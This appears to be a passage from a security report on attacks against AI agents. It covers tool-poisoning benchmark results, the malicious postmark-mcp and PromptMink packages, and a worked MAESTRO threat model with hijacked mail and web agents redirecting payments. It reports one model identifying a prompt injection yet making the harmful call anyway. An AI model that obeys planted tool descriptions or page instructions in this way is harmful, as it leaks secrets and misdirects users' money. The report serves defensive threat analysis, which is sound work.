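Wang, Gao and colleagues built the first large benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, using 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each of the 1,348 test cases added one malicious tool, and they ran the cases on 20 model settings. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

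The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). The most successful type changed an argument in a call that the user had requested (46.7%). This matters for payments, where altering a single field is an attack of this type. Poisoned tools disguised as background processes, such as a security check, succeeded least often (26.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases.

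More capable models were often easier to fool. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The models tested are now old, and the scores need careful interpretation. A test counted as a failed attack if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because the attack was meant to avoid such a conspicuous call. Nearly a fifth of the failures were of this kind, and a real company would not consider them safe.

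Other researchers can't easily rescore MCPTox results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the benchmark provides finished labels but no scoring program. A replacement program could score only 203 of the 1,348 cases, because the rest lacked the signals it needed. On those 203, its labels largely matched the published ones.

A smaller benchmark, *When the Manual Lies* (2026), ran 32 test cases five times each on eight models. Against GPT-4o, attacks that aimed to run commands, inject code or leak sensitive information succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The agent also completed the user's own request in at least 99% of runs, so a user who saw only the answers would not have noticed the attack.

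Shaikh and Montaruli's study is the most useful for current systems. In July 2026, they ran 18 models through eleven frameworks and one plain programming interface, with 45 attack scenarios. Each run had a legitimate server with five working tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate canary server recorded any attempt to contact the attacker's address. Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 22.9% were vulnerable.

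| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

"Vulnerable" covers several outcomes. The canary received a request in 742 runs (8.1%), and that request contained the secret in only 255 (2.8%). These figures probably understate the danger, because in 1,067 of the other vulnerable runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which merely recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained.

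Refusals have become much more common in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in ten runs, and in four of them it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A defender testing a system should therefore count tool calls, regardless of what the agent writes.

The ranking of models is less certain than the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable in 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs but in 70.9% of MCPTox's cases. The model may have seldom called tools at all in Shaikh and Montaruli's newer test. The success rate of attacks on it was the same in nine of the frameworks, which is consistent with that explanation, and the researchers did not measure whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack. The same explanation is less likely to account for the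 very low rates of the newest Claude models, because many of Opus 4.8's runs ended in an explicit refusal. However, the scenarios are based on published techniques that may have been in the models' training data, so an attacker who writes new tool descriptions for a particular model could succeed more often.

The framework made little difference in most cases, as nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the component that executes tool calls rarely completed those that sent data out. The model still generated those calls, so a change to that component could remove the protection. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate,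 34.4%.

All these tests begin after someone has connected the malicious server, so they don't measure how often attackers manage to get one connected. Most involve a single agent, so they cover only the first step of an attack on a multi-agent system.

### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It let AI assistants send emails through the email service Postmark. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own MCP server on npm. The first 15 versions were clean, but version 1.0.16 secretly blind-copied every outgoing email to an address outside the user's control. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

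The attacker had copied Postmark's genuine code from a public repository and added one line, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the fake's code, including the author's name. That name, which would have reassured a developer who checked it, belongs to the person who made the genuine project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

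In Snyk's timeline, the tool's first version appeared on 15 September and its last on 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days at most. This doesn't support Koi's description of a tool that earned its users' trust over months.

The amount of harm is also unclear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, assuming that a fifth of them were in active use, estimated about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It calls these figures a guess. Paubox gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the package to send mail. None of these accounts names a victim. They do establish that the package contained a working backdoor and that anyone who sent email through the later versions was exposed.

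The tool's description was harmless throughout. The model called the tool to send an email, and the server sent it and reported success. Snyk also describes the attack as a backdoor in the code rather than a poisoned prompt. Even Claude Fable 5's resistance to malicious tool descriptions would have made no difference.

### PromptMink

A longer campaign targeted developers of cryptocurrency software. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report for the security company ReversingLabs, traces it through 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

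The attackers used two layers of packages. The bait packages offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code of their own, but they depended on payload packages that searched the computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. When npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait packages to use it, so the bait packages kept whatever reputation they had built.

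On 28 February 2026, a change to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent, added the malicious code to the project. The change record lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Pezo also found that a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had described using one of the bait packages to create a cryptocurrency in January.

Pezo concludes that coding agents may have been the real targets, because the packages came with unusually persuasive documentation. This is plausible, but two known users are weak evidence for it. A co-author credit also doesn't show who chose the package, since the human developer may have asked for it by name. Pezo attributes the campaign to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima, based on the campaign's targets and servers.

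According to Pezo, the trading agent ran the malicious code and exposed credentials that gave access to its user's wallets. Pezo does not say how much, if anything, was stolen. The confirmed harm is therefore exposure, as with postmark-mcp, although in this case at least one affected project has been identified.

### Whose job is it to check?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses of this kind to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass on the server's information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft, replying about AutoGen, and deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, both treated an MCP server as something the user has already decided to trust.

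That last position has some merit. If a developer installs a malicious package and runs it under their own account, its code can read their private keys directly, without tricking a model into reading them. A framework that checked descriptions would offer little protection.

The argument is weaker when the server runs elsewhere or has few permissions of its own. A user may trust a company to supply exchange rates without trusting it to choose who gets paid. A poisoned description lets a server with no access to the bank act through an agent that has it, which makes the agent a confused deputy. A useful threat model would record what each server is trusted to do, rather than just labelling it "trusted".

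### What each defence misses

**Scanning descriptions** is the only defence in this group with a measured result. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for encoded text, unusual length and phrases that resemble instructions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and raised false alarms on 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly ones that referred to another tool for legitimate reasons. It missed instructions phrased as policy, written in another language or placed outside the description. An attacker can also test a description against a public scanner and rewrite it until it passes.

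**Pinning** means accepting only the exact version that someone approved. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and rejects anything that doesn't match. Invariant Labs and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning, though neither tested it. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept out the backdoor, but a company that first installed the package two versions later would have pinned a version that contained it. Pinning also has to cover a package's dependencies, or a bait package can bring in a new payload. With a remote server, the client can pin the description but not the code behind it. A pinned package also stops receiving security fixes until someone approves an update.

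**Re-approval on change** has a person review what changed in those updates, so it depends on what that person can see. Cursor's confirmation window hid the stolen key, and a window that compared only descriptions would have shown no change when postmark-mcp turned malicious. People who see frequent harmless updates also learn to approve them without looking.

**Signing** a package, like signing a message between agents, proves its origin but not the sender's good intent. The attacker behind postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the malicious ones, with their own key. A signature helps only if the client already knows which key belongs to Postmark, and Postmark had published no such package on npm, so there was no genuine signature to compare. Signing works better against someone who tampers with an honest maker's package in transit.

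**A curated registry** offers only tools that a reviewer has accepted. This can remove crude imitations, and a company can keep a short list of its own. But a reviewer who examined a PromptMink bait package alone would have found working code and no malware. Reviews also take time. ReversingLabs detected the first payload package on 25 September, 12 days before npm removed it.

**Sandboxing** runs the tool where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. It would have limited PromptMink if the sandbox held no valuable keys. But the tool's description still enters the model's context, and the agent may then use its own access to follow instructions in it. A sandbox can also miss theft through a permitted service. The fake Postmark server sent the extra copies through Postmark itself, so a rule that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped them. Only a check on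 each email's recipients would have caught them.

For the accounts-payable assistant, the simplest measure is to take the converter away from the payments agent. An ordinary program can call the converter before the clerk sees the payment list, so no model reads its description. The program should accept only a number from the converter and check it against a second source of exchange rates. The converter can run in a sandbox without access to the company's files or credentials, pinned to a version whose code a developer has read.

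An attacker who controls the converter could still return a rate that is wrong by half a percent. That might pass the comparison, and the company would overpay or underpay its foreign suppliers by that much. The attacker would gain only if they were also one of those suppliers.

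## How MAESTRO organises the threats

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) gives teams an order in which to check their own systems for all these attacks. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model to the marketplace where agents meet their users, and lists threats for each. Ken Huang introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog on 6 February 2025. Huang heads DistributedApps.ai, which offers training and consulting on generative AI, and co-chairs the Alliance's working groups on AI safety.

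### The case against the older methods

Huang reviews six existing methods and finds gaps in all of them. He accepts STRIDE as a starting point, but objects that it does not cover adversarial machine learning, which means misleading a model with specially made inputs or training data. He also thinks it is poorly suited to autonomous behaviour and leaves out interactions between agents.

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages, from a company's objectives to an analysis of risk and impact. Huang considers it good for setting priorities, but laborious and short of guidance on threats such as copying a model or manipulating an agent's goal. LINDDUN is a checklist of seven privacy threats, such as linking records to the same person. It helps with agents that handle personal data, but it doesn't cover poisoned data or denial of service.

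Some of these objections are stronger than others. LINDDUN was meant only for privacy. PASTA is a procedure, so a team can use it to analyse AI threats. STRIDE already has categories for much of what Huang finds missing, since poisoning a model's training data is tampering, and getting an agent to use rights that the attacker lacks is elevation of privilege.

Unlike Bishop Fox, which used a travel-booking agent, Huang doesn't try any of the methods on an example system. Bishop Fox treats STRIDE and MAESTRO as complementary because STRIDE sorts threats by category and MAESTRO sorts them by the part of the architecture where they arise.

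### The seven layers

Huang lists 50 threats across the layers.

**Layer 1, Foundation Models,** covers the model an agent runs on. The threats include adversarial examples (inputs made to cause errors), model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make the model misbehave). A company that rents its model can do little about a backdoor except choose its supplier carefully and test the model's behaviour.

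**Layer 2, Data Operations,** is where the system processes and stores data. It includes databases and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's context. Threats to this layer include data poisoning, data tampering and compromised RAG pipelines. Huang uses "data poisoning" for training data, so a false note in an agent's long-term memory fits better under data tampering.

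**Layer 3, Agent Frameworks,** covers the toolkits developers use to build agents, such as AutoGen. An attacker might put malicious code in one of the framework's libraries, tamper with software the framework depends on, or send input that the framework mistakenly runs as code.

**Layer 4, Deployment and Infrastructure,** covers the systems that run the agents, in the cloud or on a company's own servers. The threats include malicious code in container images (the packages from which servers start programs), tampering with the scripts that set up servers, and lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one machine uses it to reach others.

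**Layer 5, Evaluation and Observability,** contains the tests, logs and alarms that show how agents behave. Attackers can feed false data to the monitoring system to hide an incident, or rig a benchmark in favour of their own agent. Badly configured logs can also leak secrets without an attacker's help. Tampering with this layer can do indirect damage by hiding attacks on other parts of the system. In Unit 42's session-smuggling demonstration, for example, the log held the extra messages that the user would not normally see.

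**Layer 6, Security and Compliance,** covers the controls that protect the other layers. The threats Huang lists include poisoning the data an AI security agent relies on, evading the agent and taking control of it.

**Layer 7, Agent Ecosystem,** is where agents interact with users, business applications and other agents. It has 13 threats, the most of any layer. They include impersonating a legitimate agent, tampering with the registry that lists agents, and posting false ratings to promote a malicious agent.

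Several threat names appear in more than one layer. Denial of service, for example, is listed in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5, where it means overwhelming the data stores, the framework, the servers and the evaluation system respectively. An analyst who records only the name leaves out which of these needs protection.

### Why layer 6 cuts across the others

Huang calls layer 6 a vertical layer, meaning that it applies to all the others. In the accounts-payable assistant, for example, permissions control who can change the supplier database (the data layer), which tools the payments agent can call (the framework layer) and who can log in to the server (the infrastructure layer). An analyst who treated security as a separate component and examined it once could easily check the server login and forget the database.

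The threats Huang lists for the layer are much narrower than its description. All seven concern AI agents that do security work, such as looking for intrusions. The accounts-payable assistant has no such agent, so an analyst who used only the list could conclude that layer 6 was empty.

Later guidance is more useful here. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes the layer as the controls and compliance measures that protect the entire system. *MAESTRO Layers*, part of a community playbook, includes logins, stored passwords and keys, and policy enforcement in it. One of the playbook's questions is whether authorisation carries through the agent from end to end. Answering that question would have exposed the weakness in the software-update agent that deleted the firewall logs.

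### Threats that cross layers

An attack can start in one layer and do its damage in another. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the container infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The model learns from that data at its next update (layer 1). Each team might see only its part of this attack.

He names five cross-layer threats:

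- **Supply chain attacks** compromise a component in one layer to affect others. A malicious library in an agent framework, for instance, can harm everyone who uses agents built with it.
- **Lateral movement** means using access to one layer to break into the next, as in the container example.
- **Privilege escalation** means gaining rights in one layer and using them in another.
- **Data leakage** exposes one layer's sensitive data through another, such as bank details that end up in a log.
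- **Goal misalignment cascades** begin when one agent acquires a wrong goal, perhaps from poisoned data, and passes it to others as they interact.

Supply chain attacks and lateral movement also appear in the lists for single layers. They become cross-layer threats when the attack spreads from one layer to another. An attacker who moves between two servers stays within layer 4, but one who moves from a server to the agents' data has crossed into layer 2.

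The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner called TITO that could flag a database query as open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. But the scanner did not detect that the query's contents came from a model's tool call, which came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries without a check. Its developers added MAESTRO's classification to catch such chains.

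This is the developers' account of their own tool, and a careful data-flow diagram would have shown the same path without MAESTRO's layers. MAESTRO adds a separate step to search for such paths, so that a team doesn't stop after checking each part.

### The six steps

Huang's procedure runs as follows:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers, and define what each agent can do, what its goals are and how it interacts with the others.
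2. Go through each layer's list of threats and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers, by asking how a weakness in one could affect another.
4. Estimate each threat's likelihood and impact, and rank the threats.
5. Plan defences for the threats that matter most.
6. Put the defences in place, keep watching for new threats and update the model as the system changes.

Step 1 covers the first of threat modelling's four questions, which is what the team is building. Steps 2 and 3 cover what can go wrong, and steps 4 to 6 cover what to do about it. The fourth question, whether the team did a good enough job, gets less attention. Monitoring can reveal some mistakes, but no step requires anyone to test the finished threat model. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses, appears only on a list of possible defences.

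Huang's article tells the analyst to use a risk matrix but doesn't contain one. It recommends controls tailored to each layer but doesn't give a control for each threat. The playbook expands the six steps into ten phases, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists a risk matrix, checklists for each layer and a 30-minute version for beginners. According to the playbook's *Overview*, MAESTRO is probably more than a team needs for a simple call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

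### How OWASP adopted the layers

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, took up MAESTRO within three months. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, dated 23 April 2025, applies the organisation's existing catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents and uses MAESTRO's layers to organise the analysis.

Each entry in the catalogue, such as "T2, Tool Misuse", names a kind of attack, and the layers show the analyst where to look for it. The playbook, which is based on the OWASP guide, lists the main threats for each layer. For example, it puts tool misuse under Agent Frameworks and identity spoofing under Agent Ecosystem.

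The guide also lists four features of agents that make threats worse: they behave unpredictably, act on their own, need managed identities, and communicate with each other. For example, if an expense-approval system gives different answers to the same claim, an attacker can resubmit a false claim until it passes. These features help with step 4, because the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can act without approval.

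OWASP's adoption gave the framework a much larger audience, but it doesn't show that the method finds more threats than other methods do. The guide's three case studies cover an expense-reimbursement system, the agent framework ElizaOS and MCP. The playbook's *Case Studies* presents them as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, list several threats involving planning and delegation that they think the guide lacks.

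### Where the three attack classes fall

Huang's article has no separate entry for any of the three attack classes, partly because the classes describe what an attacker controls and MAESTRO's layers describe where a component sits. But Huang also names specific threats, and an analyst will search those names for the attack at hand. The table shows the nearest matches for the three classes.

| Attack | Nearest entry in the 2025 article | Where the entry appears | What it leaves out |
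|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator compromise | Compromise of a higher-level agent to control subordinates | Hierarchical agent pattern | An orchestrator that acts on a false status report |
| Sub-agent hijacking | Agent goal manipulation; agent tool misuse | Layer 7 | How a hijacked agent spreads the attack to its colleagues |
| Tool poisoning through a package | Compromised framework components; supply chain attacks | Layer 3 | Packages that are tools and not part of the framework |
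| Tool poisoning through a registry | Compromised agent registry; malicious agent discovery | Layer 7 | Registries that list tools |
| Tool poisoning through a description | Inaccurate agent capability description | Layer 7 | Hidden instructions in a tool's description |

**Orchestrator compromise** appears outside the layers, in a later section on eight common designs for agent systems. In one of these, the hierarchical pattern, higher-level agents control subordinates. Huang describes an attacker who gains control of a higher-level agent and uses it to make the others do harm. He recommends secure communication, strong access controls and regular monitoring.

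Those defences are suited to stopping an attacker who has broken into the orchestrator's software, but they do much less against a fake error message that a legitimate agent passes on.

**Sub-agent hijacking** is harder to place because "compromised agents", the layer 7 threat whose name seems to fit best, means something else. Huang defines it as malicious agents that pose as legitimate services, which leaves out a hijacked mail-reading agent. "Agent goal manipulation" is closer, since it covers an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do. "Agent tool misuse" covers what the hijacked agent may do next.

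MAESTRO splits **tool-ecosystem poisoning** between layers 3 and 7. A malicious library in a framework belongs to layer 3, while a false listing in a registry belongs to layer 7. Neither layer's threat list includes instructions hidden in a tool's description.

The term "orchestration attacks" in layer 4 is also likely to confuse readers. Huang uses it for attacks on container-management systems such as Kubernetes. An engineer worried about a compromised orchestrator could follow that entry and secure the servers without examining how the orchestrator chooses its next agent.

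Indirect prompt injection has no entry in any of the seven layers either. The article lists prompt injection with jailbreaking, under a pattern for conversational agents that accept a wide range of input, but the scenario it gives, in which a person writes prompts to get past a model's safety filters, describes only jailbreaking.

### How later users filled the gaps

Since the start of 2025, people applying MAESTRO have had to decide where the missing threats belong. Most put the orchestrator in layer 3. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) places orchestration and decision-making between agents there, and *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) does the same with the logic that runs an agent's loop. This is sensible, but it extends the original layer, whose listed threats concern the framework's software.

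An analysis can assign a component to a MAESTRO layer without examining attacks on it. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* studies agents that write programs to call their tools. It places the orchestrator in layer 3 but excludes attacks on it, because it assumes that the orchestration logic outside those programs is benign. That assumption may be reasonable for the paper's subject, but a company that copied the analysis would have to examine the orchestrator separately.

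Huang's later work covers more of the attacks described here. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, June 2026) assigns layers 3 and 7 to the confused deputy that arises when one agent hands work to another, and layers 1 and 3 to prompt injection that changes an agent's intent. For the confused deputy, Huang recommends scoped permissions that give the second agent strictly less authority than the first.

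Tools are harder to place consistently. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) puts weaknesses in how an agent uses tools in layer 3 and its interactions with external tools in layer 7. *MAESTRO Layers* similarly lists tool definitions and MCP servers under layer 3, but external services and the "MCP ecosystem" under layer 7. It's unclear which layer an MCP server belongs in if a stranger published it and a company installed it.

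### What the scattering costs a defender

An analyst could reasonably assign the poisoned converter description, which sends foreign payments through a clearing account, to any of three layers. It fits layer 3 because it is a tool definition, layer 7 because the converter came from a public registry, and layer 1 because the attack works only if the model follows it.

The disagreement matters when a company divides the work by layer. The team responsible for the framework may assume that whoever approves outside software checks the descriptions. The people who approve the software may scan its code and assume that the framework handles text. Both teams can then complete their checklists without anyone reading the descriptions.

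It also makes totals unreliable. If one threat model has six threats in layer 3 and another has two, the first system may have a weaker framework, or its analyst may have put tool descriptions there. An analyst could also list the same description as three separate threats, which would exaggerate the number of problems.

A written rule for assigning threats to layers can reduce these problems. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, places changes to a tool's metadata in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object the attacker has changed. It uses layer 1 only when a threat depends on the model's behaviour. Other analysts might choose a different rule, but a written one lets readers see why each threat is in its layer.

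For a multi-agent system, the simplest remedy is to record the attack class next to the layers. The converter's entry would then read "tool-ecosystem poisoning", followed by the layer where the attack enters and the layer where it does harm. One person should be responsible for the whole entry, even if several teams supply the defences. The entry would still show how many places a defender could stop the attack, which is the useful part of the scattering.

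### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2*, released on 22 June 2026, has ten layers, up from seven, and groups them into three domains. It also adds cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. These enforce what the Alliance calls a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls over the agents. The aim is to build security into a system from the start.

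The domains follow a reference architecture that the Cloud Security Alliance released on the same day, *AI Agents: Architecture and Control Plane*:

| Layers | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge |
| 4–7 | Agency, Environment, and Execution |
| 8–10 | Governance and Accountability |

The Alliance's public summaries name the domains but not the ten individual layers, so it is unclear whether version 2 has an entry for orchestrator compromise or whether it keeps tool threats together. The new emphasis on identity should help more against impersonation than against hijacking.

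In September 2026, the page for version 2 still had an open-peer-review label, meaning the Alliance was inviting comments and could change the text. There was no sign of a final version.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) explains how MAESTRO fits with the organisation's other frameworks. MAESTRO is used to identify risks, and a separate Agentic Trust Framework supplies the controls to address them, so a company that adopts only MAESTRO still needs a way to control its agents. The Agentic Trust Framework has four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal", and an agent is given more autonomy as it shows that it can be trusted.

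The seven-layer version remains in use: *Beyond the Mandate*, which appeared in August 2026, two months after the release of version 2, uses all seven original layers. Changing over will take some care because the numbers no longer match. Servers were in layer 4 of the original, but infrastructure now belongs to the domain that covers layers 1 to 3. A reader of version 2 who sees "layer 4" in an older note could look in the wrong part of the system, so threat models should record the version as well as the number.

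### Unreliable descriptions of MAESTRO

Many pages about MAESTRO, including some technical papers, get its name or layers wrong. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) expands the acronym as "Multi-layered Agent Ecosystem Security, Trust, Risk, and Operations". ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO* expands it as "Multi-Agent Environment Security Threat and Risk Operations". SecurityCareers.help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier* gives the right name and layers but wrongly credits the framework to OWASP.

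Mislabelling a layer is a more serious error than getting the acronym wrong, because it can hide a threat. The ai-blackteam page calls layer 4 "Tool Integration" and puts MCP servers there, but layer 4 in the original is infrastructure. Anyone who used that page to read another company's threat model would mistake infrastructure threats for tool threats.

Kumar's article *MAESTRO*, updated in June 2026, lists "orchestration" as one of the seven layers and omits security and compliance. Readers using that list could easily place the orchestrator, but would not be prompted to check permissions across the system. *CSA MAESTRO / CSA Agentic Trust Framework* departs further from the original framework, with data in layer 1, observability in layer 6 and the supply chain in layer 7.

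*Securing Agentic AI* correctly describes MAESTRO's original seven layers, but its threat table uses labels that aren't among them, such as "Planning + Reasoning" and "Memory + Coordination". These labels may describe the system well, but matching them to another MAESTRO threat model takes guesswork. An analyst who borrows a threat from a source like this should work out the threat's layer again from its description and Huang's article.

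## A worked threat model with MAESTRO

The accounts-payable assistant is small enough to take through all six of Huang's steps. The company is fictional, and the scores and owners below are illustrative.

### Step 1: sort the parts into layers

Each threat here belongs to the layer of whatever the attacker changes, and the layer where the harm occurs is recorded separately. An altered description of the currency converter is therefore a layer 3 threat, because tool descriptions belong to that layer, even though the package came from a layer 7 registry.

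| Layer | Parts of the assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model behind the four agents |
| 2. Data Operations | Invoices, web pages that the researcher reads, the shared memory, the supplier database |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The agents' instructions, the loop that runs them, their messages to each other, tool descriptions |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The server that runs the agents and the converter |
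| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Nothing yet |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Passwords and keys, the clerk's approval, the rule that only finance staff can change the supplier database |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The clerk, the suppliers, the public registry, the bank's payment interface |

The first finding is the empty row. The design covers agents, tools and memory but has no log, so after a false payment nobody could work out what the mail reader had read. The company therefore adds a log of every message and tool call. The closest published parallel is an expense-reimbursement agent in *Case Studies*, where one threat is an attacker who deletes selected audit entries, so the log should sit where the agents can't edit it.

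Step 1 also covers what each agent can do. The web researcher has a weakness unrelated to payments. It reads strangers' pages, can read the shared memory, and can send data out by visiting a web address that contains the data. These three abilities together make up Willison's "lethal trifecta".

### Step 2: find threats within the layers

A full analysis would produce dozens of threats. Here is one for each attack class:

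- **Orchestrator compromise:** A dishonest supplier emails an attachment that imitates a notice from the bank saying that last week's payment failed. The mail reader passes this on as a status report, and the orchestrator puts the invoice on the payment list again. The company pays twice, both times to the correct account.
- **Sub-agent hijacking:** An invoice contains a planted instruction, and the mail reader reports the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's.
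- **Tool-ecosystem poisoning:** An update changes the converter's description, which now tells the payments agent to send foreign payments through a "clearing account" that belongs to the attacker.

An analyst who worked only from Huang's lists could easily miss the double payment.

### Step 3: follow an attack across layers

The payments agent has instructions to compare each account number with the supplier database. An attacker who only gets a false number onto the payment list should therefore fail at the last step. An attacker who only changes the converter's description has a different problem, because the resulting payment won't match the list that the clerk approved. Doing both gets around both obstacles:

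1. The attacker publishes an update to the converter. Its new description claims that stored account details are often out of date and that the payment request contains the current ones.
2. A new supplier, whose bank details finance staff have already entered in the database, sends its first invoice. The web researcher looks the supplier up and finds a page that the attacker wrote. The page announces a new account number and tells any agent reading it to report the number as confirmed. The researcher does so.
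3. The orchestrator accepts the report and puts the new number on the payment list, which the clerk approves.
4. The payments agent sees a different number in the database, follows the converter's description and pays the attacker.

The attacker has changed a tool description (layer 3) and a web page (layer 2), and the money leaves through the bank's interface (layer 7).

| Link | Trust boundary crossed | Cheapest control |
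|---|---|---|
| The converter's description changes | Public registry to currency converter | Pin the approved version |
| The web researcher reports a false number | Public web to web researcher | Reject any report from it that contains an account number |
| The orchestrator accepts the number | Agent to agent | Have a program fill in account numbers from the supplier database |
| The payments agent pays | Payments agent to payment interface | Block any account that the database doesn't list for that supplier |

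All four controls are settings or short programs outside the model. *Case Studies* recommends this for preventive controls in general, because a model might not follow an instruction.

Blocking unknown accounts at the bank's interface is the most useful control, because it works however the false number arrived. It would also stop the hijacked mail reader, but not the double payment, and it fails if a fraudster persuades finance staff to change the database itself. Pinning the converter leaves the payments agent's original instruction in force, but the company then depends on a model to follow it. The filter on the web researcher's reports misses a number that the researcher writes to shared memory, where the orchestrator may read it later.

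The third link is a common pattern. OWASP describes a hypothetical logistics network in which an attacker gets one warehouse agent to report that it is short of a critical part. A central planning agent trusts the report and orders other warehouses to send their stock, which creates real shortages elsewhere. Like the orchestrator, the planner acts on one agent's report when it could check another record.

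### Step 4: rank the threats

The table scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It then shows the effect of approval through a separate channel, in which the clerk sees both the destination account and the account in the supplier database, then confirms each payment by phone.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Likelihood with confirmation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
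| Mail reader reports the attacker's account number | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Converter's description redirects foreign payments | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| False failure notice causes a double payment | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Web researcher leaks invoice data | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Four-link attack | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The hijacked mail reader starts at the top of the ranking because anyone can email an invoice. The converter is harder to attack, but if compromised it could redirect every foreign payment until someone noticed. The four-link attack requires both controlling the converter and having a convincing web page, so it can't be more likely than the harder of those two requirements.

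With confirmation in place, the double payment moves from third place to first, because both account numbers on the clerk's phone are correct and checking them doesn't reveal the duplicate. The data leak also now ranks above the converter. A company that added only confirmation would have dealt with its worst threat but not with these two.

The new order depends on a guess about how carefully the clerk checks. If the clerk often confirms without reading, the mail reader's likelihood might fall only to 3, and its score of 12 would keep it at the top. The company can test this by putting wrong account numbers into trial runs and counting how many the clerk confirms.

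The scale is also crude. Confirmation should help against the four-link attack, but the score can't reflect this because the scale has no value below 1. An attack with a likelihood of 4 isn't twice as likely as one with a likelihood of 2, so a one-point difference between two products, such as 9 and 8, means very little.

### Scoring one threat with AIVSS

For step 4, OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) offers an alternative to the simple 1-to-5 scale. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It then raises the rating according to what the agent can do:

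uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already use the attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if controls are weak or missing, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is how far the score can still rise. The agent's abilities can therefore add little to the score of a flaw already rated 9.4, but a lot to that of a minor flaw.

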